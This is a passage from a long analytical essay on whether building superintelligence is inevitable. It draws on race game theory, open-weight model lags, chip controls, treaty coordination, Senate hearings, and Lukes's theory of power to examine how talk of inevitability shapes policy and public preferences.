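*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) examines two well-known books that show the difference. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used surveys to forecast that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century. According to the paper, Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023) roots the change in "an autonomous logic of technological development", which leaves people much less to decide.

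The advice doesn't follow from a forecast, however confident. A treaty with one chance in twenty of preventing a catastrophe might be well worth attempting. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, noticed that people who feared extinction from AI had spent years on the hugely ambitious project of designing a perfectly safe superintelligence, while dismissing a slowdown as too hard to coordinate. She had no firm view on whether any particular slowdown was a good idea, but she objected that people held the idea to a stricter standard. Writing a few months before the pause letter of 2023, she agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject.

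Barnett and colleagues make all three claims. They predict full automation, say it will come "regardless of what choices we make now", and end with an invitation to apply for a job at Mechanize. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that people who really believed this would have no need to recruit. This objection is hasty, because Barnett and colleagues accept that bans can cause delay, and they may want staff to speed automation up. But if choices can move the date by decades, then the question legislators face, whether anyone builds superintelligence in the next twenty years, is still open.

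### Who wants to build it

Few people on either side dispute that superintelligence is feasible. Borretti, who wants to prevent it, thinks engineers can probably improve on the brain, because evolution can't plan ahead or easily undo its mistakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this much sooner.

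It is less clear who wants advanced AI. The leading American companies do, and some of their leaders have presented building it as a national duty. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

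China's aims are less clear. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they don't see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the real race as one among mostly American companies. China could be hiding its intentions, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is.

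Whether a government wants to build also depends on how dangerous it thinks building is. Grace shows this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to spend 1 unit on building. If only one builds, that player takes the other's 10 units. But if either builds, there is some chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses 10 units. The table gives a player's best choice and its expected payoff compared with that of the alternative.

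| Chance of destruction | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | build (9 against 0) | build (−1 against −10) |
| 50% | hold back (0 against −1) | build (−6 against −10) |
| 100% | hold back (0 against −11) | hold back (−10 against −11) |

When building is safe, this is an ordinary arms race and both players build. When building is certain to be fatal, neither does. When the chance that it is fatal is 50 percent, each player does best to copy the other.

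In Grace's figures, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, where *p* is the chance of destruction, so a player whose rival holds back does best to build only if *p* is below 45 percent. If the rival is building, it is better to build too until *p* reaches 90 percent. Grace made up these numbers, and extinction should count as a loss far more than ten times the cost of the research. If it counted as a loss of 100 units, a player whose rival held back would do best to hold back too at any risk above about 8 percent. The 90 percent limit would not change, because a rival who builds creates the same danger whether or not the other player joins in.

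So two governments that both put the risk at 30 percent could race or hold back, depending on what they expected of each other. Neither the American nor the Chinese government now talks as if the risk were nearly that high. On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Both governments may be right about the risk, but judgements about risk can change, so they are weak support for the claim that no choice matters.

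### Whether anyone could stop them

The best evidence that nobody can stop everyone from building advanced AI comes from open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them, and nobody can take them back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measured how long these models take to match the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

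They are also cheap. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, puts the lag at two to five months and the cost at about a tenth of the proprietary price in some uses, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). In one web design test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, with a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of words), beat Claude Fable 5, with a list price of $50. If the American companies all stopped tomorrow, a Chinese company could plausibly match today's public frontier by the spring.

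That is a serious objection to a halt by one country but a weaker one to a joint halt, because the lag measures how fast a developer can follow others. A follower knows that a level of performance can be reached, and often roughly how to reach it. If the leaders stopped, it would have to find the next step itself. The gap may also be wider than it looks. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reports tests by the firm Artificial Analysis suggesting that Chinese open models trail by more than people had estimated, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A model that is cheap to use may also have been very expensive to develop.

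Borretti's case against inevitability rests mainly on expense. Borretti counts in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly and keep hiring each other's staff. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" Borretti asks. The count is too low because it leaves out Google, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. But even a few dozen companies, nearly all in two countries, are few enough to regulate if both governments want to.

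Both governments could also act through the supply of chips. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. Washington restricted chip sales to China and then loosened the rules several times, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions. It has also enforced the rules weakly, partly by choice.

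Rendall and colleagues want to avert a race but are cautious about controls. States might not accept the inspections that a ban would need. The least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone, and a 2020 count found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Presumably few of those projects could have paid for a frontier training run, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Control over chips would then stop working, though nobody knows how soon that would happen.

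The politics are also discouraging. When Trump and Xi met in September, the two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and to set up the channel for reporting incidents, but they didn't agree on any limits. The two leaders still disagreed in November, when Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This is good evidence that no coalition will form soon, but it doesn't show that a coalition would fail if one did form. A coalition that included the United States, China and the main chip-making countries could probably prevent superintelligence for some years, though perhaps not permanently.

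### Cloning, the bomb and the printing press

People have held back from valuable technologies before. Grace lists nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering among many others. In the 1970s biologists suspended some recombinant DNA experiments until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in California. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing half a million people a year. Countries have mostly avoided cloning people or editing their genes, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

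Barnett and colleagues respond to the best known of these cases. They argue that countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job for a similar price. They concede that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that a cloned genius takes decades to grow up, so a country that abstains loses nothing for a generation. They think the real test is a technology that has no substitute and quickly gives its owner an overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to control them.

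Drago complains that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any abandoned technology must not have been decisive. That would be fair if they judged a technology's importance only afterwards. But nobody doubted the importance of nuclear weapons, and the evidence from them is mixed. Borretti notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted the bomb. None of them built it, and only nine states have it today. A country that can count on an ally's protection gives up less by abstaining, so these refusals are not quite as strong evidence against inevitability as they seem.

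Nine states have nuclear weapons, which is few given that even North Korea could build them. If nine states built superintelligence, a prohibition would have failed completely, because its supporters think one uncontrolled system could be enough to cause the catastrophe they fear. Nuclear non-proliferation, which slowed the spread of the bomb, never had to prevent even one from being built, because it began after the first bombs existed.

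Barnett and colleagues' other examples of failed restraint only partly fit AI. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers without containing Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. In each case, a government was trying to contain something that already existed and was easy to copy. The same is true of published model weights, and an attempt to recall Kimi K3.1 Pro would surely fail as the encryption controls did. But the next frontier model does not exist yet, and building it requires a great many chips in very large data centers.

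### When one developer holds back

The history of invention gives some support to the claim that restraint changes only who builds superintelligence. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones even without Bell.

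Barnett and colleagues conclude from simultaneous inventions, such as the telephone, that technologies arrive almost by themselves once their prerequisites exist. Drago replies that an available idea can go unused, since the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts. Also, nobody was trying to prevent the telephone. Simultaneous invention shows that a technology will still arrive if one inventor stops and the others continue, which anyone who proposes a joint limit already accepts.

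A developer may achieve something by slowing down even if its rivals do not. Grace built a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one version, unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race. The player should still choose safety, because getting the rival halfway to a safe system is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace warns that the model is crude and that other plausible numbers reverse the result, but it is enough to show that restraint may affect when advanced AI is built and how good its safeguards are, as well as who builds it.

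### Ten states and a treaty

Suppose ten states are considering a limit on superintelligence, and each will join only if it expects at least six others to join. All ten will join if each expects the other nine to join, and none will join if each expects the others to refuse. In both cases, their expectations turn out to be correct. Both outcomes are stable, since no state regrets its choice once it sees what the others did.

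Partial membership doesn't last. With eight members, the two states outside want to join because eight others are already in, while with four members, each wants to leave because only three others are in.

Now an adviser tells all ten governments that international limits on AI never work. They believe him and refuse to join, and he can point to the treaty nobody joined as proof. If he had told them that the treaty was sure to succeed, they would have joined, and that prediction would have been right too. The refusal therefore shows only what the governments expected of one another, not that joining was impossible.

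Diplomats can partly solve this problem by writing the treaty so that it binds no one until seven states have ratified it. A state can then ratify without the risk of being the only one restrained. But requiring too many ratifications can keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so.

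The example changes if one of the ten can build superintelligence alone and will do so whatever the others do. The other nine can still join, because each sees eight others joining, but the holdout builds it anyway. The pessimistic adviser is then right whether or not anyone believes him. But if the holdout needs chips or machines that the nine control, they can refuse to sell them, and it matters again whether they expect one another to hold firm.

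The two sides should mainly be arguing about whether such a state exists in the real world. The United States is the most likely candidate, since it has the leading companies and a president who rejects restraint. But Trump says he rejects it because China will win if America holds back, and in China, calls for a slowdown have looked like an American attempt to keep its lead. Both objections are about what the other country would do, as we would expect if there were two stable outcomes. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, though, and the United States may already own enough chips to finish building advanced AI without anyone's help. Grace concluded, more hopefully, that if only fear of China keeps the United States from limiting AI, China could propose a mutual limit and expect the United States to accept.

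### Six hearings in the Senate

If belief can decide the outcome, it helps to know what lawmakers have heard. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of about three lines, drawn from 15 hours of testimony, into themes. She used Lukes's third dimension of power to guide her reading.

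Leach found that industry witnesses often voiced three understandings of AI, which senators took up. The first was that AI has tremendous potential benefits, such as curing cancer, and the second was that AI is inevitable. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are building a technology that carries American values and has to stay ahead of China's.

William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Altman described two options for his company, releasing its systems gradually or building a very powerful one in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that he omitted the option of not building it. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned the experts who wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement.

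Blumenthal was making a forecast, but as a legislator he was one of the people who could have made it false. He described a gold rush without law enforcement, which is a problem for legislators to solve, and offered it as a reason why they wouldn't. He did not say that a pause would be a bad idea, so he left the question undecided on its merits.

Leach goes further and attributes the senators' views to the industry's influence, but her evidence for that is thinner. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third, so Booker can't have picked up the metaphor from Dally's testimony. It is a cliché that either man could have found anywhere. The themes also rest on one scholar's reading of the testimony, and another might have grouped the passages differently.

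Her counts of witnesses are inconsistent. The description of her method and the appendix both give 21, but elsewhere she writes that industry representatives made up 10 of 16. Ten of 21 would be slightly under half, which would not support her statement that the participants overwhelmingly represented the industry. She also has no comparison case, such as hearings on another technology or in another country's parliament, that might show whether legislators who hear less talk of inevitability are more willing to consider stopping.

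The witness list is also evidence against the view that supporters of a pause were simply excluded. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had signed the pause letter, testified at the hearing where Blumenthal dismissed a pause. Russell also gave the largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least 14 quadrillion dollars, which shows that people outside industry also expected huge benefits and could do so while supporting a pause. Blumenthal later proposed the federal testing programme with Hawley, so he had not concluded that legislation was useless.

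Leach also regards many of the promised benefits as hype. The models of 2026 have made that judgement outdated, but her findings about inevitability don't depend on it. They establish that senators and witnesses talked as if nobody could stop the development of AI, and that the chairman set aside a pause for that reason, though not that he would otherwise have pursued one.

### Forecasters who can change the outcome

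A committee chairman who predicts that Congress will not act is partly predicting his own behaviour, and so is a chief executive who says that somebody will build superintelligence soon. Such predictions can be sincere and well supported and still help bring about the predicted outcome, as the one from the adviser to the ten states did.

An inevitability claim is an exercise of power when someone uses it to keep people from considering an option they could have chosen. This will seldom be power in Bachrach and Baratz's strict sense. If an executive gives a senator sound evidence that a limit would fail, that is influence. If he knows the evidence rules out only a halt by one country, but tells her that nobody can stop AI, that comes close to manipulation. If he believes what he tells her, he isn't manipulating her, but she may still drop the idea of a limit. Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition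 of a nondecision covers that case too, because it doesn't require intent.

A speaker's interests are a reason to check the claim, but they don't refute it. Rendall and colleagues think some people who promote the story of a race with China probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that essays Altman and Amodei published in 2024 present AGI as the natural end of human progress, and *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that such stories narrow the range of policies people consider viable. Both works analyse texts, so they can't show that these stories led a legislator to give up a proposal. Amodei has since named a belief that would lead Anthropic to stop, which he would have no reason to do if he thought no choice mattered.

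An honest forecast usually includes details that others can check: a date, a probability, which state will build advanced AI regardless, how it could finish without anyone else's chips, and what would change the forecaster's mind. "The United States and China will not agree to a limit before 2029" is a forecast of this kind, and probably a good one. A senator who accepts it can still hold a hearing on what such a limit would require, so that a later government can use the findings. "It's coming whether we like it or not" gives her nothing to check and suggests that a hearing would be a waste of time.

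Sanders has heard the same claims as Blumenthal but still proposed a ban, so the claims have not convinced every senator that the question is closed. To show that they convinced others, a researcher would need notes or testimony from members who wanted a limit but gave up because they thought nobody could stop AI.

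## Power over what people want

The third dimension of power keeps people from wanting something in the first place. A senator who gives up on limiting AI because she thinks nobody can stop it is not an example, since she still wants the limit. This dimension is the hardest to show because the people subject to it will sincerely say that they have no complaint.

### Wants and interests

In 1974 Lukes started from a definition he thought every side of the debate shared, that one party exercises power over another when it affects the other in a way that goes against their interests. The sides disagreed about what counts as an interest. For Dahl's school, people's interests are the policies they openly favour. Bachrach and Baratz also counted grievances that never reach the political system. Lukes went further and counted what people would want if they could choose, since their present wants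 may come from a system that works against them.

If power can shape what people want, their contentment doesn't prove that they consent. Bachrach and Baratz presumed agreement wherever an investigator could find no grievance, and Lukes objected that this ruled out manipulated agreement by definition. People may accept their position because they can imagine no other, or because they think it natural or ordained by God. Lukes suggested that getting others to have the desires you want them to have is "the supreme exercise of power". He had in mind ordinary means, such as upbringing, the mass media and control over information, rather than the conditioning in *Brave New World*.

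Lukes calls the result a latent conflict, in which the interests of the powerful clash with the real interests of people who may not be aware of the clash. In a latent issue, by contrast, identifiable people already want something that no decision-making body has taken up. An engineer who secretly wants her company to stop working on superintelligence is part of a latent issue. If she is sincerely enthusiastic about the work, but only because her employer told her things that aren't true, there may be a latent conflict.

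Whether there is one depends on what she would otherwise have thought. In Lukes's 1974 account, her real interests are what she would choose "under conditions of relative autonomy", and in particular free of the power in question. An analyst can propose what those interests are, but the person herself has to choose them.

The evidence for such a counterfactual is usually indirect. Lukes suggests watching what people do when power over them weakens, as it did for the Czechs in 1968, when their Communist government relaxed its control. In normal times, researchers can watch how people respond to chances to escape a low position. In India, lower castes regularly tried to rise by adopting the customs of the Brahmins, although to outsiders even the people at the bottom seemed to accept the caste hierarchy. This example is ambiguous, because people who try to rise within a hierarchy may still approve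 of it. The mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered hope of escape from caste, are better evidence that they did not accept the hierarchy.

### What Lukes changed

In the 2005 edition of his book, Lukes reprinted the essay and called its definition of power "entirely unsatisfactory". He now argued that power is an ability, which someone can have without using, and that it can benefit the people subject to it. His original definition therefore covered only domination, which he now described, borrowing from Spinoza, as making people less free to live as their own nature and judgement dictate.

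Lukes also changed his view of interests, and this matters more for superintelligence. The 1974 essay treated each person's interests as if they never conflicted. He later accepted that people have many conflicting interests and that no list of the real ones is final. Which ones count depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. A translator with a serious illness may have an interest in the fastest possible medical research, in keeping her job, and in not dying because somebody lost control of an AI system. Anyone who says her real interest lies in a prohibition, or in rapid development, has chosen among these interests for her.

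Lukes's later comment on Gary uses the idea better. Gary's steelworkers may have accepted dirty air because they feared for their jobs. Lukes says their real interest was in having both clean air and work, which would have required national pollution controls so that no town lost out. An American who supports building superintelligence only because she expects China to build it may be in a similar position. A limit on both countries might suit her better than either a race or the United States stopping alone. She may be choosing sensibly from poor options, and a researcher can ask who or what narrowed them without claiming that she is confused.

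Lukes has never required the powerful to intend the effect, but they must have been able to find out about it. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its managers don't know about the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, also separates people who dominate knowingly from those who don't realise they are doing it, and thinks the difference matters morally. By Lukes's standard, an executive who sincerely tells the public that nobody can stop superintelligence may still be exercising power if he could have checked the claim.

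### Who decides what others really want

Polsby warned against this kind of argument before Lukes wrote, because an analyst who can assign real interests to a class of people can dismiss any disagreement from them as false consciousness, and nothing they say will count against him. Colin Hay later objected that Lukes had cast the ordinary person as an "ideological dupe" and the academic as enlightened, looking down from an ivory tower.

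Ted Benton asked harder questions, which Lukes quotes at length. How would anyone know when the powerful party's influence had been reduced enough? What if a third party was influencing the person instead? Would she even be the same person if her upbringing had been completely different? Lukes leaves the choice to her, but someone else still has to decide under what conditions her choice counts.

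Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company, makes friends in the AI safety movement and signs a call for a prohibition a year later. Supporters of the prohibition will say she is finally free of her employer's influence, while her old manager will say her new friends have influenced her. Her signature is consistent with both explanations, so a researcher would learn more from engineers who had left to teach or farm and no longer depended on either group.

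Lukes replies that an outsider's judgement is unavoidable but can rest on evidence. He cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's description of women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose members quickly stopped valuing traditions of deference. He adds the condition that nobody else was putting pressure on the women, which partly concedes Benton's point.

He also gives "false consciousness" a more modest meaning: the effect of a power to mislead people, for example through censorship or disinformation. This power is always partial, and people can knowingly live with an illusion. Saying that a company misled someone about a risk doesn't imply that the speaker knows what is best for her. A researcher can also check the claim by comparing what the company knew with what it told her. This is the most defensible version of the idea, though it covers less than Lukes originally wanted, since upbringing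 and habit can shape people's wants without anyone telling them anything false.

People may also have good reasons for staying quiet. The sociologist Charles Tilly listed possible reasons why subordinates don't rebel all the time: they may be resisting covertly, they may be getting enough in return, they may lack the means, or they may be unaware of their true interests. His last answer was "All of the above." The political scientist Adam Przeworski emphasized what people get in return, arguing that workers consent to capitalism while they can improve their lives within it. He also argued that a few individuals can be mistaken, but a delusion can't last on a mass scale. A shopkeeper who uses an AI model to do her accounts in an hour instead of a weekend has a good reason not to resent the company that made it.

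But a delusion may not need to last. Lukes recalls the saying that you can't fool all the people all the time, and Joseph Schumpeter's reply that fooling them in the short run is enough, because short-run events can change history permanently. If superintelligence is irreversible, as its opponents fear, mistaken consent has to last only until somebody builds it. A mistaken refusal would be easier to correct, but the correction would come too late for people who had died waiting for a cure that superintelligence might have provided.

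### The miners' silence and the peasant's bow

John Gaventa, who studied with Lukes at Oxford, tried to apply the theory to a coal valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). A British-owned company had bought most of the land there in the late nineteenth century. The residents were poor, and much of the valley's wealth went to owners they never met. Gaventa wanted to know why they so rarely protested.

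Gaventa explained this by past defeats. Miners had rebelled in the early 1930s, and the local authorities and employers had crushed them. He argued that repeated defeats first make people hold back deliberately, because they expect to lose again. Over time they may come to feel powerless and stop seeing their situation as something they could challenge. So the third dimension of power can grow out of the first two, without anyone setting out to shape what people want. When reformers challenged the corrupt leaders of the miners' union around 1970, miners in the area largely stayed loyal to those leaders. Some of this loyalty may have been reasonable, since retired miners relied on the union for their pensions.

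If Gaventa's sequence held for AI, supporters of the 2023 pause letter would have started asking for less after it failed. In 2025 campaigners instead asked for more, a prohibition that would last until scientists agreed and the public consented. Defeat may have had more effect on people who never signed anything, but nobody can establish that from how the campaigners behaved.

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the anthropologist James Scott distinguished two theories of how domination shapes what people believe. In the "thick" theory, people come to believe that the order they live under is right, while in the "thin" theory they believe only that it is natural and unavoidable. As Lukes quotes him, "The thick theory claims consent; the thin theory settles for resignation." Someone who thinks superintelligence will be good for humanity fits the thick theory, and someone who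 dreads it but thinks it is inevitable fits the thin one.

Scott rejected both theories for the slaves, serfs and untouchables he studied. He thought they mostly saw through their masters' claims and pretended to agree to stay safe. In private they told jokes and stories against the masters, which he called a "hidden transcript". His epigraph is an Ethiopian proverb: "When the great lord passes, the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." He also pointed out that slaves and peasants rebelled quite often and nearly always failed, so if they misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

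Lukes replies that Scott took his evidence from places where the coercion was obvious. People whose masters beat them can easily see that they are not free. Where coercion is milder and inequality is harder to see, people may be more likely to accept what the powerful tell them. Scott also conceded that the evidence from Gaventa's valley gave some support to both theories. The same person may feign some beliefs and sincerely hold others, so an engineer who jokes privately about her chief executive's speeches may still share his view of China.

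### Five kinds of quiet

Suppose that a congresswoman asks a public meeting whether anyone should build superintelligence, and five people who might have objected say nothing.

A teacher wants advanced AI built as soon as possible. She learned about it from an AI company's course that described the cures it might bring but left out the company's own warnings of catastrophe. If the omission explains her enthusiasm, the company has shaped her preference.

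A translator used to want strict limits on AI. After years in which limits looked hopeless, he has decided that they were a silly idea and that he never much liked translating. The social theorist Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. People don't notice this change as it happens, unlike the deliberate effort to want less that the Stoics recommended.

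Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately produce such states of mind. Lukes thinks Elster failed to justify this doubt, and adds that power can encourage people to adapt without anyone intending it. A survey after the Bengal famine may show such adaptation. In 1944, 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, although women's health and nutrition were significantly worse. The economist Amartya Sen took this as a sign that the women had quietly accepted deprivation.

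An engineer at an AI company may want every company to stop building advanced AI but tell her colleagues the opposite because she fears for her career. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), and used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Suppose that one of ten engineers will speak out alone, a second will join once one person has spoken, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. But if the second engineer waits for two people instead of one, only the first speaks, even though all ten want what they wanted before, so the number of people who object in public is a poor guide to how many object.

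In a case of resignation, a father dreads superintelligence and will tell anyone who asks, but he sees no point in raising it because he thinks the decision is out of his hands. Finally, in a case of ignorance, a nurse has never heard that companies are trying to build AI far more capable than people, so she has no view to hide or give up. Her ignorance needn't be anyone's doing, since she may just have been busy.

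All five look the same from the platform, but they should react differently if their circumstances change.

| Person | Promised anonymity | Shown that a limit could work | Given full, accurate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (shaped) | No change | No change | May turn against building |
| Translator (adaptive) | No change | Old wish may return | Little change |
| Engineer (concealed) | Says she wants a limit | Waits for others to speak | Little change |
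| Father (resigned) | No change | Starts to press for a limit | Little change |
| Nurse (ignorant) | No view | No view | Forms a view |

A researcher who meets each person only once will find the translator the hardest to tell apart from the teacher, since neither now wants a limit. Records of what the translator said ten years ago would show that his wish had changed, and when. If the teacher read everything, including the warnings, and still wanted superintelligence built, that would be good evidence that the course had not misled her into wanting it.

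### Three accusations

Opposing camps in the AI debate all accuse someone of shaping what the public wants or worries about. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity and wants an international "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen celebrates technology and markets in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms AI does to marginalised communities, wants those communities to help shape research and considers it legitimate to refuse to build a system.

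Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, since each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. But that condition matters, because a doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist. The comparison is more persuasive in showing that each text leaves its readers very few alternatives. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest interviews to find out how such ideas reach policymakers.

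**Talk of inevitability.** Supporters of a limit say that people who hear often enough that superintelligence is coming will stop wanting to prevent it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan writes that once people accept AGI as inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says that the supposed AI race gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The strongest version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. Executives, senators and journalists can all repeat a forecast they believe, and a citizen who hears no other forecast will reasonably spend her time on something else.

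This explains resignation well, but people who are resigned to an outcome still wish it were otherwise. If most people say they would rather nobody built superintelligence but expect that somebody will, talk of inevitability may have discouraged them from acting without changing what they want. Critics of such talk would have to find people like the translator to show that it had changed what people want.

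O'Sullivan mainly criticises talk of superintelligence itself. He argues that company leaders who warn of extinction while racing to build AGI present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians, and that this draws public attention away from what their products already do. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices set workers' routes and monitor their breaks. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at violent and abusive material so that AI systems can learn to filter it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination but, as O'Sullivan points out, its strongest requirements applied to developers of very large models.

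The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate harm from data centers by arguing that AI has the best chance of solving climate change. The institute also says such talk pushes aside people with practical knowledge, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI.

Müller and Spielkamp make the most careful version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but object to measuring them by expected lives lost. If the future could hold a trillion people, this method counts a 1 percent chance of extinction as an expected loss of ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive and outweighs any injustice to a warehouse worker. They add that this kind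 of risk is convenient for companies, since profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

Some of these critics also relied on doubts about the technology. The AI Now Institute cited a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought scaling current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Progress in 2026 has made that survey much weaker evidence, but the argument still holds because a real danger can draw attention away from other problems as easily as an imaginary one.

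The argument applies less well to demands for a prohibition, because companies that may profit from awe at what they are building would not profit from a law against it. O'Sullivan himself says that whether to pursue AGI is a choice of values for citizens, and he would accept international limits on the most dangerous research. Present harms can also crowd out superintelligence, as they did in Sanders's data center bill, which quoted the demand for a prohibition but left it out of the operative sections.

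**Talk of catastrophe.** Supporters of rapid development say that wealthy donors have cultivated fear of AI. In his manifesto, Andreessen treats fear and regulation as enemies of progress and dismisses cautious critics with references to *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. A stronger case would start with the people who lose from delay. A patient whose disease an AI system might help to cure in 2029 doesn't know that a slowdown would deprive her of the treatment, so she has no grievance and nobody organises on her behalf. She fits Lukes's account of latent conflict at least as well as anyone in Gary. Donors also fund the research institutes, fellowships and campaigns that encourage her to fear AI.

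Some of the best evidence for this comes from people who want more regulation. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation), has given $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the foundation had access, but not that it had influence. The plan that the four senators published in 2024 called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development, which a successful campaign of fear would be unlikely to produce. Groups on the other side, including Leading the Future, also have a great deal of money.

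Knowing who funded the warnings doesn't show whether they are right, either. Donors also paid for much of the early research on both sides of the debate over whether smoking causes cancer, and the side that said it does was correct.

### What could prove them wrong

Each accusation needs a falsifiable prediction. To test the effect of claims that superintelligence is inevitable, researchers could randomly assign people to read either that nobody can stop it or that governments could, then ask what they want and what they would do about it. If the inevitability message only makes people less willing to act, it produces resignation. If it also makes them want superintelligence more, and the effect lasts for months, it shapes preferences.

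A similar experiment could show whether reading about extinction makes people care less about biased or intrusive AI. But readers may be able to worry about both while a committee has time for only one hearing, so researchers would also have to count hearings, budgets and staff over several years, and compare countries where superintelligence became prominent at different times. Crenson's work on air pollution suggests that the result could go either way. He found that issues can crowd one another out, but also that issues affecting a whole community tend to promote one another, so alarm about superintelligence might bring more attention to warehouse workers.

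Critics who say the campaigns created the fear could test this by comparing similar communities that the campaigns did and didn't reach. If people in both are equally afraid, campaign spending did not cause the fear, which might have come from films, from using the products, or from the companies' own statements.

Even a clear effect would not establish domination. Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because the person persuaded changes her mind for reasons she accepts. A campaign that accurately describes a danger changes what people want, and so does a company that accurately describes a cure. Anyone who alleges domination has to show that the message misled people or hid an option from them, and should accept the same test for their own side's messages.

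## What the public wants, expects and says

The five people who kept quiet at the congresswoman's meeting might answer an anonymous poll. American pollsters have asked about slowing, pausing or banning advanced AI many times since 2025. The results bear on three explanations of why no legislature has decided whether anyone should build superintelligence.

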